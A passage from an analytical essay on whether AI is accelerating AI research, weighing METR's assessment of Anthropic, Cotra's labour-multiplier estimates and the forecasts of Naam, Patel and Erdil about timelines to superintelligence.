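Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed an unusually good result from its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior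 executive at the laboratory, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the situation changed very quickly.

The highest estimate comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises. Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next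 year.

The factor of two is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's plausible range as about 1.3 to 3. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors.

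### What a doubling of progress implies about research labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to infer how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts this factor at 2 to 3.

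She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that σ is 1. Research effort then grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to grow by

2<sup>2</sup> to 3<sup>2</sup> = 4 to 9 times

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar benefit, of about 12 times. She describes it as each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much more useful than having nine extra colleagues.

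The result depends heavily on σ. With equal weights and σ at 2, AI would have to multiply labour only about 3 to 6 times to raise research effort by a factor of 2 to 3. With σ at 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double research effort. If METR is right about Anthropic, that is some evidence against a very low σ, even in a company whose experiments are expensive. The evidence is weak because the weights might not be equal and the company's experiment compute kept growing.

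A similar speed-up in efficiency gains, of 2.5 to 3 times, would shorten the worked example. If efficiency would otherwise double every eight months and compute still grew fourfold a year, developers would close the 1,000-fold gap in 1.5 to 1.7 years instead of 2.8. If efficiency would otherwise double every 13 months and compute stayed fixed, they would need about four years instead of 10.8. Both estimates assume that LLMs would help as much with an unfamiliar method as they do with LLMs, which they learned about in training.

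Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. One extrapolation implied that by September, leading models would complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length OpenAI measured in its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length Google measured (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

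Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the others, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But METR's evidence about Anthropic also came largely from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't rebut his main point. Agents that are good at such tasks could still be poor at the messier work of developing a new method. Even if the time horizon grew more slowly in real work, the central estimate of capability returns in Tadepalli's model would stay above 1 unless growth fell to under a third of the assumed rate.

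### Forecasts that allow for a new paradigm

Cotra's calculation extrapolates from the progress of LLMs, so it can't apply if they stall. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, whatever the method. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he said he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. His forecast could come true through a new paradigm, especially if LLMs helped to find one. But a major reason he changed his mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics using current methods.

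Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. He has long argued that research on algorithms needs experiments and real-world data as well as thought, so AIs doing the research could not speed it up very far on their own. His median also allows time for a new paradigm. If someone found the right method in 2029, its developers could take the 10.8 years of the fixed-compute example and still finish around 2040.

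Neither forecast includes an estimate of how long a takeoff would last if LLMs stalled. A stall in the next year or two would undermine Patel's more, because a successor would have to appear and surpass the best human experts by 2030. By Alexander's formula, the chance of an idea as important as the transformer within three years is only 25%, and its developers would then have about a year left to finish.
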